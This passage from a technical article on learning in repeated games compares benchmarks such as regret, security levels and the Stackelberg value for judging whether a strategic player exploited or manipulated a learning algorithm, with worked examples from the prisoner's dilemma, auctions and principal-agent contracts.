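Down is always better for the leader here, so the only Nash equilibrium is down and right, where each player gets 0. The leader can again make the follower indifferent by mixing up and down evenly, and can then get it to choose left. The payoffs are again 2.5 for the leader and 0.5 for the follower, but now the follower has gained 0.5 because its Nash payoff was 0. The first two conditions still hold, but the third does not, because the follower's security level is also 0.

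Whatever the leader commits to, a follower that best-responds earns at least its minimax payoff, so it never falls below its security level. With the security level as the baseline, no fixed commitment therefore counts as exploitation once the follower has fully adapted, even if the leader gets almost all of the benefit.

In the prisoner's dilemma, committing to a fixed mixture of moves achieves nothing, because the follower's best reply is always to defect. In *Leadership scenarios in prisoner's dilemma game* (Babajanyan, Melkikh and Allahverdyan, 2019), the leader instead commits to a reaction. The follower moves first. If it defects, the leader defects too, and if it cooperates, the leader cooperates with a fixed probability m. With the payoffs used here, a cooperating follower earns 3m and the leader earns 5 − 2m. The follower does better by cooperating when m is above ⅓. At m = 0.4,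 the leader earns 4.2 and the follower 1.2, the same lopsided payoffs as in the repeated game.

The leader earns more as m falls, so a greedy leader pushes the follower's payoff down almost to its security level. No other outcome would improve both players' payoffs, but their combined payoff of 5.4 is less than the 6 from mutual cooperation.

Babajanyan and colleagues argue that the unequal arrangement can be more stable than an equal one. The leader is always tempted to break its promise and defect for a payoff of 5, but this gains it only 0.8 under the unequal arrangement, compared with 2 under mutual cooperation. The follower can punish the leader by defecting, which lowers the follower's payoff by 0.2 a round and the leader's by 3.2. To deter the leader, the follower needs more than one round of punishment for every four broken promises, compared with more than one for every broken promise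 under mutual cooperation. A follower with limited power to punish might therefore accept unequal terms. This helps explain why such an outcome could last, but it doesn't make the division fairer.

### The Traveler's Dilemma

Commitment can also benefit both players equally. In the Traveler's Dilemma, which Kaushik Basu introduced in 1994, two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. If the numbers are equal, both receive that amount. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number receives that number plus 2, and the other player receives it minus 2.

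A player always gains by naming one less than the other player, as long as the other's number is above 2. A player who would otherwise name 100 does better by usually naming 99 and very occasionally naming 2. Once neither player names 100, the same reasoning removes 99, then 98, and eventually everything except 2. In the only Nash equilibrium, each player receives 2, which is also the security level.

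Leonardos and Melolidakis calculated the leader's best commitment, which is to name 100, 99 or 97 with equal probability. The follower can do no better than name 99, so the payoffs are

u_S = (97 + 99 + 99) / 3 = 98⅓

u_L = (101 + 99 + 95) / 3 = 98⅓

Both players come close to the 100 that each would get if both named 100, and neither gains an advantage from leading or following. Each gains more than 96 over either baseline.

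The equality is partly due to the rules of this game, which keep the players' payoffs within 4 of each other in every round, so a leader has little room to gain at the follower's expense. In the prisoner's dilemma, the difference can be as large as the temptation payoff. The example shows that commitment need not be exploitative, but it doesn't show that commitment usually benefits both sides.

It also raises doubts about the Nash baseline. When people play this game in experiments, they choose numbers much closer to the commitment solution than to 2. Compared with the Nash payoff, a shaper that led a person to earn 90 would seem to have helped them greatly, although the person might have earned about as much anyway. Some learning programs, however, do reach the equilibrium. Leonardos and Melolidakis point out that players in this game converge to it under fictitious play, a learning rule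 in which each player best-responds to the other's average past behaviour. Whether 2 is a realistic alternative therefore depends on who is playing, which can't be determined from the payoff table.

### Choosing between the two

In the prisoner's dilemma, the security level is even easier to meet than the naive-pair baseline. A shaper can take up to 4⅓ per round and still leave the learner with its security level of 1.

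A failure is again more informative than a pass. A fully adapted learner cannot fall below its security level, so when DUOS held the naive learner to 0.90, it must have profited from that learner's slowness to adapt. Some learning algorithms provably secure the guaranteed payoff in the long run, but the naive learner is not one of them. A brief shortfall is weaker evidence because it can also occur when two naive learners play each other.

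Using the lowest Nash payoff as the baseline avoids choosing among equilibria, and in a one-shot game it can be a stricter test than the security level. For example, it would count the follower's 0.5 in Conitzer's game as a loss. In a repeated game between two patient players, the two baselines are usually almost the same, because the folk theorem allows equilibrium payoffs close to the security level. If Conitzer's two players were patient and repeated the game indefinitely, the follower could earn barely more than 0.5 in equilibrium, so a payoff of 0.5 would count as almost no loss.

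A higher Nash payoff makes a more demanding baseline, but using it requires evidence that the players would have reached it, and selfish learners rarely reach mutual cooperation. Learners may also settle outside any Nash equilibrium. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff, 2019) shows that when two players each follow the slope of their own payoff, as naive learners do, they can settle at a point that is not a Nash equilibrium but would result if one player committed to a strategy. This can happen even in zero-sum games. A researcher who compared that outcome with the Nash payoff might wrongly conclude that one player had shaped the other's learning, when both were naive learners.

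## The best the influenced player could have achieved

Security levels and Nash payoffs depend only on the payoff table, not on what happened in a particular episode. A researcher can instead start from the moves both players made and calculate how much more the learner could have earned. This difference is the learner's regret, the usual measure of a learning algorithm's performance. Its size depends on which alternatives the researcher considers and whether the shaper would have reacted to them.

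Suppose a learner plays ten rounds against a shaper that uses tit-for-tat. The learner cooperates (C) in every round except the fifth and sixth, when it defects (D).

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaper's move | C | C | C | C | C | D | D | C | C | C |
| Learner's move | C | C | C | C | D | D | C | C | C | C |
| Learner's payoff | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

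The learner earns 27 points, or 2.7 per round, and so does the shaper.

### If the shaper's moves stay the same

External regret compares the learner's payoff with what it would have earned by repeating one move in every round against the same moves by the shaper. Let s_t be the shaper's move in round t, m_t the learner's move, and ū_L the learner's average payoff over all T rounds. Then

external regret = max_m (1/T) Σ_t u_L(s_t, m) − ū_L

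The shaper cooperated in eight rounds and defected in two. Against those moves, constant defection would have earned the learner 8 · 5 + 2 · 1 = 42 points, or 4.2 per round, and constant cooperation 2.4 per round. The learner actually earned 2.7 per round, so its external regret is 4.2 − 2.7 = 1.5 per round.

Swap regret lets the learner revise each of its moves separately. A rule f assigns a replacement to every move, and the learner applies it throughout the episode:

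swap regret = max_f (1/T) Σ_t u_L(s_t, f(m_t)) − ū_L

The best rule here changes every cooperation to defection and keeps the existing defections. The player would then defect in every round, so swap regret is also 1.5.

External regret and swap regret differ in games where the best reply varies. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) gives an example from rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss. Two players always show the same move as each other, and each move comes up a third of the time. Every round is a tie, and playing any single move throughout would also have averaged 0, so each player's external regret is 0. But if one player had replaced rock with paper, paper with scissors and scissors with rock, it would have won every round, so its swap regret is 1 per round. Low swap regret is harder to achieve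 than low external regret, but it limits what a shaper can gain by changing its play over time.

### If the shaper reacts

If the learner had always defected, tit-for-tat would have cooperated once and then defected nine times. The learner would have earned 5 + 9 · 1 = 14 points, or 1.4 per round, about half of what it did earn. Constant defection would have earned 4.2 per round only if tit-for-tat had kept cooperating anyway.

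*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) objects to external regret for this reason. External regret evaluates alternatives in a peculiar situation where the other player responds to the learner's original moves while the learner secretly makes different ones. An algorithm can even lower its external regret by making the alternatives look worse. A learner that always defects against tit-for-tat has no external regret but earns only 1.4 per round, while the learner in the example earns 2.7 and has a regret of 1.5.

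Arora and his co-authors propose policy regret instead. If p is an alternative policy, p_t its move in round t, and s_t(p) the move the shaper would have made in reply to that policy, then

policy regret = max_p (1/T) Σ_t u_L(s_t(p), p_t) − ū_L

If the only alternatives are constant moves, the player does best by cooperating throughout, which earns 3 per round, so policy regret is 0.3. If any sequence of moves is allowed, the player does best by cooperating nine times and defecting in the last round, when tit-for-tat can no longer retaliate. This earns 3.2 per round, so policy regret is 0.5.

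External regret can therefore steer a learner away from cooperation. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) describes a prisoner's dilemma in which two tit-for-tat players earn 0.6 each per round. The pair's external regret never shrinks, because defecting would always have looked better. Players that reduce their external regret to zero end up defecting and earn 0.2 each. The paper introduces a new measure that allows both the players and the alternatives they are compared with to respond to earlier moves. Under this measure, the tit-for-tat pair's regret vanishes.

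Sometimes no learner can keep both policy regret and external regret low. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) gives an example. If the learner's last two moves were the same, it earns ½ for repeating that move and 1 for switching. If they were different, it earns 0 whatever it does. The best plan is to repeat one move forever and earn ½ a round, but this leaves external regret of ½ a round, because switching would have paid 1 each time. A learner can eliminate this regret only by earning almost nothing.

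The same paper shows that the conflict disappears when both players use common no-regret algorithms, whose external regret shrinks to zero over time whatever the other player does. These algorithms change so slowly that a few different moves barely affect them. Two such learners stuck in mutual defection therefore have almost no policy regret either, since neither could have gained by repeating a different move. In contrast, a player who always defects against tit-for-tat has high policy regret, because steady cooperation would have earned more.

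Other agents' reactions can also make the alternatives worse than they look. In Collina, Gupta and Roth's *Repeated Contracting with Multiple Non-Myopic Agents* (2024), an investor repeatedly chooses among fund managers, who work harder when they are competing for the next contract. Their observed returns are therefore at least as good as they would have been under a guaranteed contract. If the investor's selection rule always favours better performance, low external regret also ensures low regret relative to the guaranteed contract.

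### Learning when the shaper reacts

No algorithm can keep policy regret low against every possible shaper. This follows from a version of the 2012 paper's argument, adapted here to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose one shaper cooperates forever if the learner's first move is to cooperate and defects forever otherwise, while another cooperates forever only if the learner's first move is to defect. Against either shaper, a learner that makes the right first move can defect from then on and earn about 5 per round, but after the wrong first move it can earn only about 1. A learner that doesn't know which shaper it faces can toss a coin, which gives it an average of 3 per round and a policy regret of 2. Any other way of choosing does worse against one of the two. High policy regret is therefore weak evidence that the learner's algorithm was poor.

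The problem is easier if the shaper has a short memory. The learner can repeat each move for a block of rounds and judge it by the block's average payoff. Tit-for-tat remembers one round, so blocks of ten are more than long enough. A learner that has been cooperating then averages 3 per round over the next block if it continues and 1.4 if it switches to defection. A learner that has been defecting averages 1 if it continues and 2.7 if it switches to cooperation. Cooperation earns more in both cases, so an ordinary no-regret algorithm that chooses once per block will learn to cooperate. Arora and colleagues proved that this method makes policy regret vanish against any opponent with a limited memory.

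*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) extends policy regret to games whose state changes from move to move, and *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) extends it to games in which players see only part of the state. In the second paper, the opponent's strategy in each match depends on the learner's strategies in the last few matches, much as a shaper's might. Once the learner has kept the same strategy for long enough, the opponent's response settles, and the paper uses that settled response to calculate policy regret.

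### The feasible frontier

A more generous benchmark ignores how either player would have behaved. It asks for the highest average payoff that the table allows the learner, as long as the shaper still gets a reference payoff b_S:

feasible shortfall = max { u_L : (u_S, u_L) is feasible and u_S ≥ b_S } − ū_L

A pair of payoffs is feasible if the players could produce it by mixing the four outcomes in the table. In this prisoner's dilemma, the learner's maximum feasible payoff is 5 − ⅔b_S when b_S is between 0 and 3, and 3 − 1.5(b_S − 3) when b_S is between 3 and 5. These two line segments form the feasible frontier.

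If the shaper only has to receive its security level of 1, the learner can get at most 4⅓, with the shaper cooperating in every round and the learner in a third of them. If the shaper must receive the 2.7 it earned in the example, the learner's maximum falls to 3.2. All of these benchmarks apply to the same ten rounds.

| Benchmark | Learner's payoff | Shortfall from the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
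| Best constant move or replacement rule, shaper's moves unchanged | 4.20 | 1.50 |
| Best constant move, shaper reacts | 3.00 | 0.30 |
| Best sequence of moves, shaper reacts | 3.20 | 0.50 |
| Best feasible payoff, shaper gets at least 1 | 4.33 | 1.63 |
| Best feasible payoff, shaper gets at least 2.7 | 3.20 | 0.50 |

*Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) defines a narrower maximum, called a player's value. This is the most a player can earn on average if one or both players must have no regret of a given kind, and it can be calculated with a linear program. In one of the paper's games, with payoffs between 0 and 2, a player's value is 1.6 if only its opponent must have no external regret, but 0 if both players must have no swap regret. In the prisoner's dilemma, a shaper with no external regret must defect almost all the time, so a learner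 can earn at most 1. Whether the learner could have achieved 4⅓ or only 1 therefore depends on the kind of shaper it might have faced.

### Why no regret guarantees the security level

External regret doesn't account for the shaper's reactions, but a learner whose external regret vanishes still earns at least its security level v_L on average, whatever the shaper does.

1. Let σ* be a strategy that guarantees v_L. It earns at least v_L against each of the shaper's moves, so against the moves the shaper actually made it would have averaged at least v_L.
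2. σ* is a mixture of single moves, and the average of several numbers cannot exceed the largest of them. At least one single move would therefore also have averaged v_L or more.
3. External regret, R_T, is the gap between the best single move and the learner's own average payoff. It follows that ū_L ≥ v_L − R_T.

As R_T shrinks to zero, so does any shortfall of the learner's average below v_L. The proof uses only the moves the shaper made, so it holds even if the shaper was reacting to the learner. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee an average above v_L against every shaper.

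If a learner's payoff stays below its security level indefinitely, its algorithm has failed to do what many simple algorithms can, so the loss reflects the learner's weakness as well as the shaper's pressure. In the last match against DUOS, for example, the naive learner earned about 0.56 per round. DUOS cooperated in 16.4% of those rounds, so constant defection against the same moves would have earned 1 + 4 · 0.164 ≈ 1.66 per round.

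The guarantee can take a long time to have an effect. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews the exponential weights algorithm, also called multiplicative weights, which gives each move a weight that grows with the payoff the move would have earned so far and chooses moves with probabilities proportional to their weights. With k moves and payoffs between 0 and h, its expected regret per round after T rounds is at most 2h√(ln k / T). For the prisoner's dilemma and the 1,000 rounds of a DUOS run, this bound is about 0.26.

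Even a sound algorithm can therefore average slightly below the security level. Against a player that always defects, exponential weights with Hartline's suggested learning rate would average about 0.87 over 1,000 rounds, less than the 0.90 that the naive learner earned against DUOS. But its payoff would rise over time. By the end, exponential weights would cooperate less than 1% of the time and earn almost exactly 1 per round, while the naive learner was still cooperating in most rounds and earning less than before.

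### Comparing whole algorithms

A learner's designer has to choose an algorithm before knowing which shapers the learner will meet. The best result the learner could have achieved then depends on which other algorithms the designer could have chosen.

In the 2024 paper by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, the learner knows its own payoffs but not the shaper's. It commits to an algorithm, and the shaper, who knows the algorithm, plays whatever sequence of moves is best for itself in the long run. One algorithm Pareto-dominates another if it earns the learner at least as much whatever the shaper's payoffs are, and more for some range of them. This definition compares only the learner's payoffs, whereas a Pareto improvement also requires that the shaper not lose.

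The paper proves that multiplicative weights is Pareto-dominated in some games. In its main example, the shaper has two moves and the learner has three, with the following payoffs for the learner.

| Learner's payoff | Shaper plays low | Shaper plays high |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | −1/6 | 1/3 |
| Risky | −1/2 | 1/2 |

For the first half of the game, the shaper plays high two thirds of the time, and the learner plays risky and averages 1/6 per round. The shaper then plays low in every remaining round. Multiplicative weights ranks moves by their average payoff over the whole history, and medium's average stays at least as high as safe's until the end. The learner therefore plays medium throughout the second half and loses 1/6 per round. Its average payoff over the whole game is 0, which is its security level.

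The learner has no external regret, because no single move would have averaged more than 0. But it has swap regret, because it would have earned 1/12 more per round overall if it had played safe every time it played medium.

The proof that a better algorithm exists represents each algorithm by its menu, the set of long-run patterns of play that a shaper can bring about against it. A no-regret learner never earns less than its security level, so a pattern that gives it exactly that level is the worst on the menu for the learner. If a different algorithm rules out that pattern and keeps the rest, a shaper that would have chosen that pattern must pick one at least as good for the learner. For some shapers, the replacement is strictly better for the learner.

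The result does not apply to every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, multiplicative weights learns to defect, as does any algorithm with no swap regret. The paper proves that algorithms with no swap regret are never Pareto-dominated. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) extends this result to a wider class of games using a stronger form of swap regret. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) extends menus to several learners facing one shaper.

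However, being undominated is a weak standard. A learner that always defects in the prisoner's dilemma earns 1 against a shaper with the usual payoffs, while one that plays tit-for-tat earns 3, because the shaper's best reply is to cooperate. Tit-for-tat still does not dominate constant defection, because against a shaper that enjoyed cooperating for its own sake, a constant defector would earn 5 and a tit-for-tat player only 3.

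A learner that knows something about the likely shapers can do better. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2025) assumes the learner knows a list of possible shaper payoffs and the probability of each. An efficient method then finds the no-regret algorithm with the highest expected payoff. This algorithm offers each type of shaper a pattern of play and switches to a no-swap-regret algorithm if the shaper departs from it. Without the no-regret requirement, the learner may earn more, but the best algorithm seems much harder to find when both the game and the list are large.

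The no-regret requirement can lower the learner's payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, it prevents the learner from offering mutual cooperation, because a player that cooperates always has external regret. The learner can then get a payoff of at most 1 against a shaper with the usual payoffs, even if it knows those payoffs exactly.

### Whether learning pays

Brown and colleagues ask whether two players using no-swap-regret algorithms would want to switch to something else. In almost every game that has no Nash equilibrium without randomisation, at least one player would do better by committing to a fixed strategy and letting the other adapt. The player that switches becomes a shaper, but it has the same motive as any player choosing a better algorithm. In the prisoner's dilemma, neither player can gain by switching, so both may keep defecting and earn 1 each.

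A stronger guarantee can also lower a player's payoff. Brown and colleagues describe a game in which a player facing a no-swap-regret learner earns 0 if it also uses a no-swap-regret algorithm. If the player only has to keep its external regret low, it earns at least 0 and can earn as much as 1.

A similar pattern appears in the simulations in *Hierarchies of No-regret Algorithms* (Xu, Yachbes and Zhang, 2024), but mostly for a different reason. In the paper's version of Battle of the Sexes, the players have to coordinate on one of two outcomes, each of which pays 1 to the player that prefers it and 0.1 to the other. A multiplicative-weights player averaged 0.70 against a no-swap-regret player, which averaged 0.36. The no-swap-regret algorithm learned more slowly, so it tended to adapt to the other player's preferred outcome. Raising its learning rate changed the averages to 0.53 and 0.55.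 The large gap came from the difference in learning speed, and neither algorithm was planning to influence the other.

### Benchmarks that ask too much or too little

Using the feasible frontier with b_S = 1 as the baseline makes almost any shaper look exploitative. Two players that cooperate in every round each earn 3, which is 1⅓ below the baseline of 4⅓, so each would appear to be exploiting the other. They could not both earn 4⅓, because their payoffs would then total 8⅔ per round, and the highest total in the table is 6.

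A learner could get close to 4⅓ if it also bargained hard, like the greedy leader in Babajanyan and colleagues' game, and left the shaper slightly more than 1. By this benchmark, the shaper is at fault for not accepting terms that would give the learner nearly all of the gain.

The frontier also counts wasted payoffs as if the shaper had taken them. The shortfall consists of the extra amount the learner could have earned without lowering the shaper's actual payoff, and the further amount it could have earned if the shaper had been held to a payoff of 1. The calculation gives the following results for three pairings from the DUOS tournament, with small differences due to rounding.

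| Shaper | u_S | u_L | Shortfall from 4.33 | Possible at no cost to the shaper | Possible only at the shaper's expense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA-OM | 2.90 | 2.60 | 1.73 | 0.47 | 1.27 |
| Reciprocator | 1.08 | 1.93 | 2.40 | 2.35 | 0.05 |
| DUOS | 3.96 | 0.90 | 3.43 | 0.66 | 2.77 |

Reciprocator looks more exploitative than LOLA-OM when judged by its partner's total shortfall, but it earned barely more than its security level and less than its partner. Nearly all of that shortfall was waste. DUOS wasted much less, and most of its partner's shortfall corresponded to DUOS's own high payoff.

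Regret has the opposite weakness, since a learner can have zero regret and still receive a poor share. In Conitzer's game, the leader commits to an even mixture and earns 2.5 while the follower earns 0.5. The follower is making its best reply, so its external and swap regret are both zero. Its policy regret is also zero, because the leader would have played the same mixture whatever the follower did. Yet one outcome in the table gives the follower 1 and the leader 2.

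Auctions are a more extreme case. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues cite earlier work showing that when a bidder uses certain no-regret algorithms, the seller can vary the auction over time and collect the full value of everything the bidder wins. The bidder's net gain is then zero, the same as if it had never bid.

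## When the shaper earns more than commitment would give

Regret and the feasible frontier measure how well the learner did. Most theory on playing against learning algorithms instead measures the shaper's success, by comparing what the shaper earns when it changes its play over time with the most it could earn by committing to one fixed strategy. If changing its play earns the shaper more, researchers say that it has manipulated the learner. This test uses only the shaper's payoff, so a manipulated learner can lose, break even or gain, although the word "manipulated" suggests harm.

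### The Stackelberg value

When a shaper commits to a mixed strategy π, a fully adapted learner plays a best reply b. The Stackelberg value is the most that the shaper can earn in this way:

V = max u_S(π, b), over every π and every b that is a best reply to π

The formula breaks ties between the learner's best replies in the shaper's favor. The shaper's gain from manipulation is ū_S − V, where ū_S is its average payoff. V is 2.5 in Conitzer's game and 1 in the prisoner's dilemma, where committing to a fixed mixture of moves does not help the shaper.

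Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that a shaper can get as close as it likes to V against any no-regret learner, provided that no move of the learner's can be matched or beaten in every case by a mixture of its other moves. The shaper plays its best commitment, shifted slightly so that the reply the shaper wants is strictly the learner's best. The learner then loses a fixed amount whenever it plays anything else, so a no-regret learner can play other moves in only a vanishing share of rounds. The shaper needs to know the learner's payoffs but not its algorithm.

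Hartline calls a learning algorithm manipulable if, in some game, the shaper has a strategy whose gain over V does not shrink to zero as play continues. A manipulable algorithm can therefore still be safe in a particular game. For example, Deng and his co-authors proved that nobody can manipulate a no-regret learner that has only two moves. Against such a learner in the prisoner's dilemma, a shaper averages at most 1 in the long run.

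The naive learner has no such guarantee. Against it, DUOS averaged 3.96, or 2.96 above V, and LOLA-OM averaged 2.90, or 1.90 above V, although LOLA-OM's partner still earned 2.60. Even tit-for-tat counts as manipulation by this standard. Once it has brought a naive learner to full cooperation, both players earn 3, which puts the shaper 2 above V. This happens because V covers only fixed mixtures of moves, not fixed rules for reacting to the other player's moves, such as tit-for-tat.

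### Learners that rely on long averages

Many standard no-regret algorithms are manipulable because they judge each move by its whole history. Let σ_t(m) be the total that move m would have earned in the first t of T rounds. A learner is mean-based if it rarely plays a move whose total is well behind another's:

if σ_t(m) < σ_t(m′) − γT for some move m′, the learner plays m with probability at most γ

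Here γ is a small number that shrinks to zero as T grows. Braverman, Mao and colleagues introduced this definition in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (2017) and showed that it covers multiplicative weights and several other common algorithms. The totals weight every round equally, so a mean-based learner reacts late when the shaper changes its play.

Deng and his co-authors use the following game to show how a shaper can profit from the delay. The 0.01 stands for any small positive number.

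| Payoffs (shaper, learner) | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. If the shaper plays bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is middle, and the shaper gets −2. Otherwise, none of the learner's replies gives the shaper more than 0 on average.

Suppose instead that the shaper plays top for 500 rounds and then bottom for 500, against a learner that always picks the move with the highest total. The learner plays left in the first half. By round 500 the totals are 5 for left, −500 for middle and 0 for right. Once the shaper switches to bottom, left loses 1 per round and falls below right's total after about five rounds. Middle gains 1 per round but catches up with right only at the end. The learner therefore plays right for about 495 rounds, and the shaper gets 2 in each of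 them, for an average of 0.99 per round over the whole game.

The learner averages 0, the same as it would have earned by playing right against the shaper's best commitment. By that baseline, manipulation leaves the learner no worse off, and total welfare rises from 0 to almost 1. However, the learner could have averaged about 0.5 by switching to middle when the shaper switched to bottom.

### Why low swap regret prevents manipulation

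Deng and his co-authors proved that a shaper cannot lastingly earn more than V against a learner whose swap regret vanishes, meaning that the learner could not have gained by consistently replacing any of its moves with another. The proof groups the rounds by the learner's move. In the rounds where the learner played some move b, the frequencies of the shaper's moves form a mixed strategy. With no swap regret, b is a best reply to that strategy, so by the definition of V the shaper averaged at most V in those rounds. The same is true for each of the learner's other moves, so the shaper's overall average is also at most V.

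Hartline explains that, in the game above, such a learner would keep a separate record for the rounds in which it plays each move. When it switches from left to right, the record for right starts afresh, so it doesn't include the 500 rounds in which middle did badly. Middle soon looks better than right, and the learner switches to it before the shaper can profit much.

The protection can take a long time to work. In another of Hartline's examples, the shaper earns 1 if it plays up while the learner plays left, and 0 otherwise. The learner earns a small amount, say 0.01, if it plays right while the shaper plays up, and 0 otherwise. V is 0, because the learner prefers right whenever the shaper might play up. But the learner loses so little by playing left that the shaper can earn 0.5 per round while the learner's swap regret is only 0.005 per round.

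Low swap regret also does not protect a learner from commitment itself. The follower in Conitzer's game has no swap regret, yet it loses half of its Nash payoff without any manipulation.

V is a practical benchmark partly because a linear program can calculate it quickly. The most a shaper could earn by manipulation is much harder to calculate. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a plan that earns within a certain fixed amount per round of the best plan against a mean-based learner. This result concerns the hardest games, and some games have simple optimal plans. In general, though, a researcher can calculate how much more than V a shaper earned but can't efficiently calculate how much more it could have earned.

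### Several learners at once

A shaper can manipulate a group of learners even when it could not manipulate any of them alone. In an example by Collina and colleagues, a shaper and two learners each choose heads or tails. Each learner earns 1 for matching the shaper, and the shaper earns 1 when the learners choose differently. Both learners use the same no-swap-regret algorithm and see the same history, so in every round they choose heads with the same probability p, but they randomise independently. They differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of ½ when p is ½.

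If the shaper alternates between heads and tails, the history stays balanced, p stays close to ½, and the shaper earns almost ½ per round. If it tosses a fair coin instead, one side will usually have come up more often than the other. Both learners then lean towards that side and agree more often. Every fixed mixture provably earns the shaper less than alternating does. The guaranteed gap is only about 0.00001 per round, but it never vanishes.

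The learners lose nothing compared with the coin toss, since each matches the shaper half the time either way. They could have earned 1 per round by noticing the pattern, so the example again separates the shaper's gain from the learners' loss.

Collina and colleagues compare the shaper's payoff with that of the best fixed mixture against the same algorithms, whereas Hartline compares it with V. The two tests can disagree. A learner that always cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma gives the shaper 5 per round, far above V, but the shaper gets this by defecting every round, so it gains nothing from varying its play. In the coin example, the shaper beats the best fixed mixture by alternating but can fall short of V. If the shaper tosses a fair coin, it is a Nash equilibrium for one learner to always choose heads and the other to always choose tails. A Stackelberg value that resolves ties in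 the shaper's favour is therefore 1, twice what the shaper earned by alternating.

A shaper that earns less than V has not necessarily been generous, because with several learners it may be unable to secure V. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) describes two learners that each earn 1 by coordinating on either of two outcomes, only one of which gives the shaper a positive payoff. The learners can settle on the other outcome and have no regret, while the shaper, which has only one move, earns 0 instead of its Stackelberg value of 1.

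Collina and colleagues also construct algorithms that prevent joint manipulation, but each learner has to compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. They prove that, under standard assumptions, no fast method can provide the same protection in every game.

### Budgets

Limited budgets change the benchmark. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos, 2026) studies games in which moves have costs and each player has a fixed amount to spend over all the rounds, as advertisers do in online auctions. A shaper with a budget may do better by spending heavily for part of the game and sparingly for the rest than by playing one strategy throughout. The paper's benchmark therefore lets the shaper commit to a plan of up to two phases, with the learner making its best affordable reply in each. Changing strategy halfway through, which is how the shaper beat the benchmark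 in the game with top and bottom, may therefore count as ordinary commitment when budgets are limited.

Budgets also prevent a learner from guaranteeing low regret against every sequence of moves, because it must decide how much to spend before it knows whether better opportunities will come. Fikioris and his co-authors show that a learner can still limit any shaper to the two-phase value, plus an error that vanishes over time. Their algorithm also does well whenever the shaper keeps to one strategy for a long stretch. This does not follow from the first result, because a learner with a budget can be impossible to manipulate and still have high regret against a shaper that never changes its play.

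### A contract with a learning worker

*Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest example of the difference between manipulation and harm. An employer (the principal) hires a worker (the agent) for a long series of projects. The principal is the shaper, and the agent is a mean-based learner with three levels of effort. Each success is worth 1 to the principal, who cannot see how hard the agent works and so pays the agent a share α of every success.

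| Effort | Cost to agent | Chance of success | Agent's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 1/6 | 1/2 | α/2 − 1/6 |
| Full | 1/2 | 1 | α − 1/2 |

Moderate effort becomes worthwhile when α/2 − 1/6 reaches 0, at α = 1/3. Full effort becomes as good as moderate effort when α − 1/2 = α/2 − 1/6, at α = 2/3. A principal that keeps to one contract should offer one of these two shares, plus a tiny amount so that the agent prefers the greater effort. Raising the share further would not increase effort unless it passed the next threshold.

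With a share of 1/3, the agent makes a moderate effort:

u_S = ½ · (1 − 1/3) = 1/3

u_L = ½ · 1/3 − 1/6 = 0

With a share of 2/3, it makes a full effort:

u_S = 1 · (1 − 2/3) = 1/3

u_L = 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6

The principal earns 1/3 either way, so V is 1/3 and both contracts are optimal commitments.

Now suppose the principal pays 2/3 for the first half of the T rounds and nothing after that. In the first half the agent makes a full effort and earns 1/6 per round. When the payments stop, full and moderate effort both have a total of about T/12, because each would have earned 1/6 per round, and no effort has a total of 0. From then on, full effort loses 1/2 per round and moderate effort only 1/6, so the agent drops to moderate effort at once. The total for moderate effort then falls by T/2 · 1/6 = T/12 and reaches 0 just as the game ends. Until then, working still looks better on average than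 doing nothing, so the agent works unpaid for the entire second half. The averages are

u_S = ½ · 1/3 + ½ · 1/2 = 5/12

u_L = ½ · 1/6 − ½ · 1/6 = 0

| Contract | Principal | Agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 throughout | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2/3 throughout | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| 2/3 for half the time, then nothing | 5/12 | 0 | 5/12 |

The principal has manipulated the agent and gained 1/12 over V. Relative to the 1/3 contract, the agent loses nothing and total welfare rises by 1/12, but relative to the 2/3 contract, the agent loses 1/6 and total welfare falls by 1/12. Only the second comparison supports Guruganesh and colleagues' claim that the principal's extra profit in this example comes at the agent's expense and lowers total welfare.

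V is the same for both contracts, so it doesn't determine which one is the right baseline, but a tiny change in the cost of full effort would. If full effort cost slightly more than 1/2, the 1/3 contract would be the principal's only best commitment, and the manipulation would look harmless. Guruganesh and colleagues use a variant like this to show that manipulation can raise total welfare. If full effort cost slightly less than 1/2, the 2/3 contract would be the only best commitment, and the agent would appear to lose almost 1/6.

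An agent with no swap regret would stop working soon after the payments stopped, and the principal could not earn more than 1/3. Whether this would help the agent depends on the contract the principal chose instead. Under the 1/3 contract, the agent would earn 0, the same as when it was manipulated.

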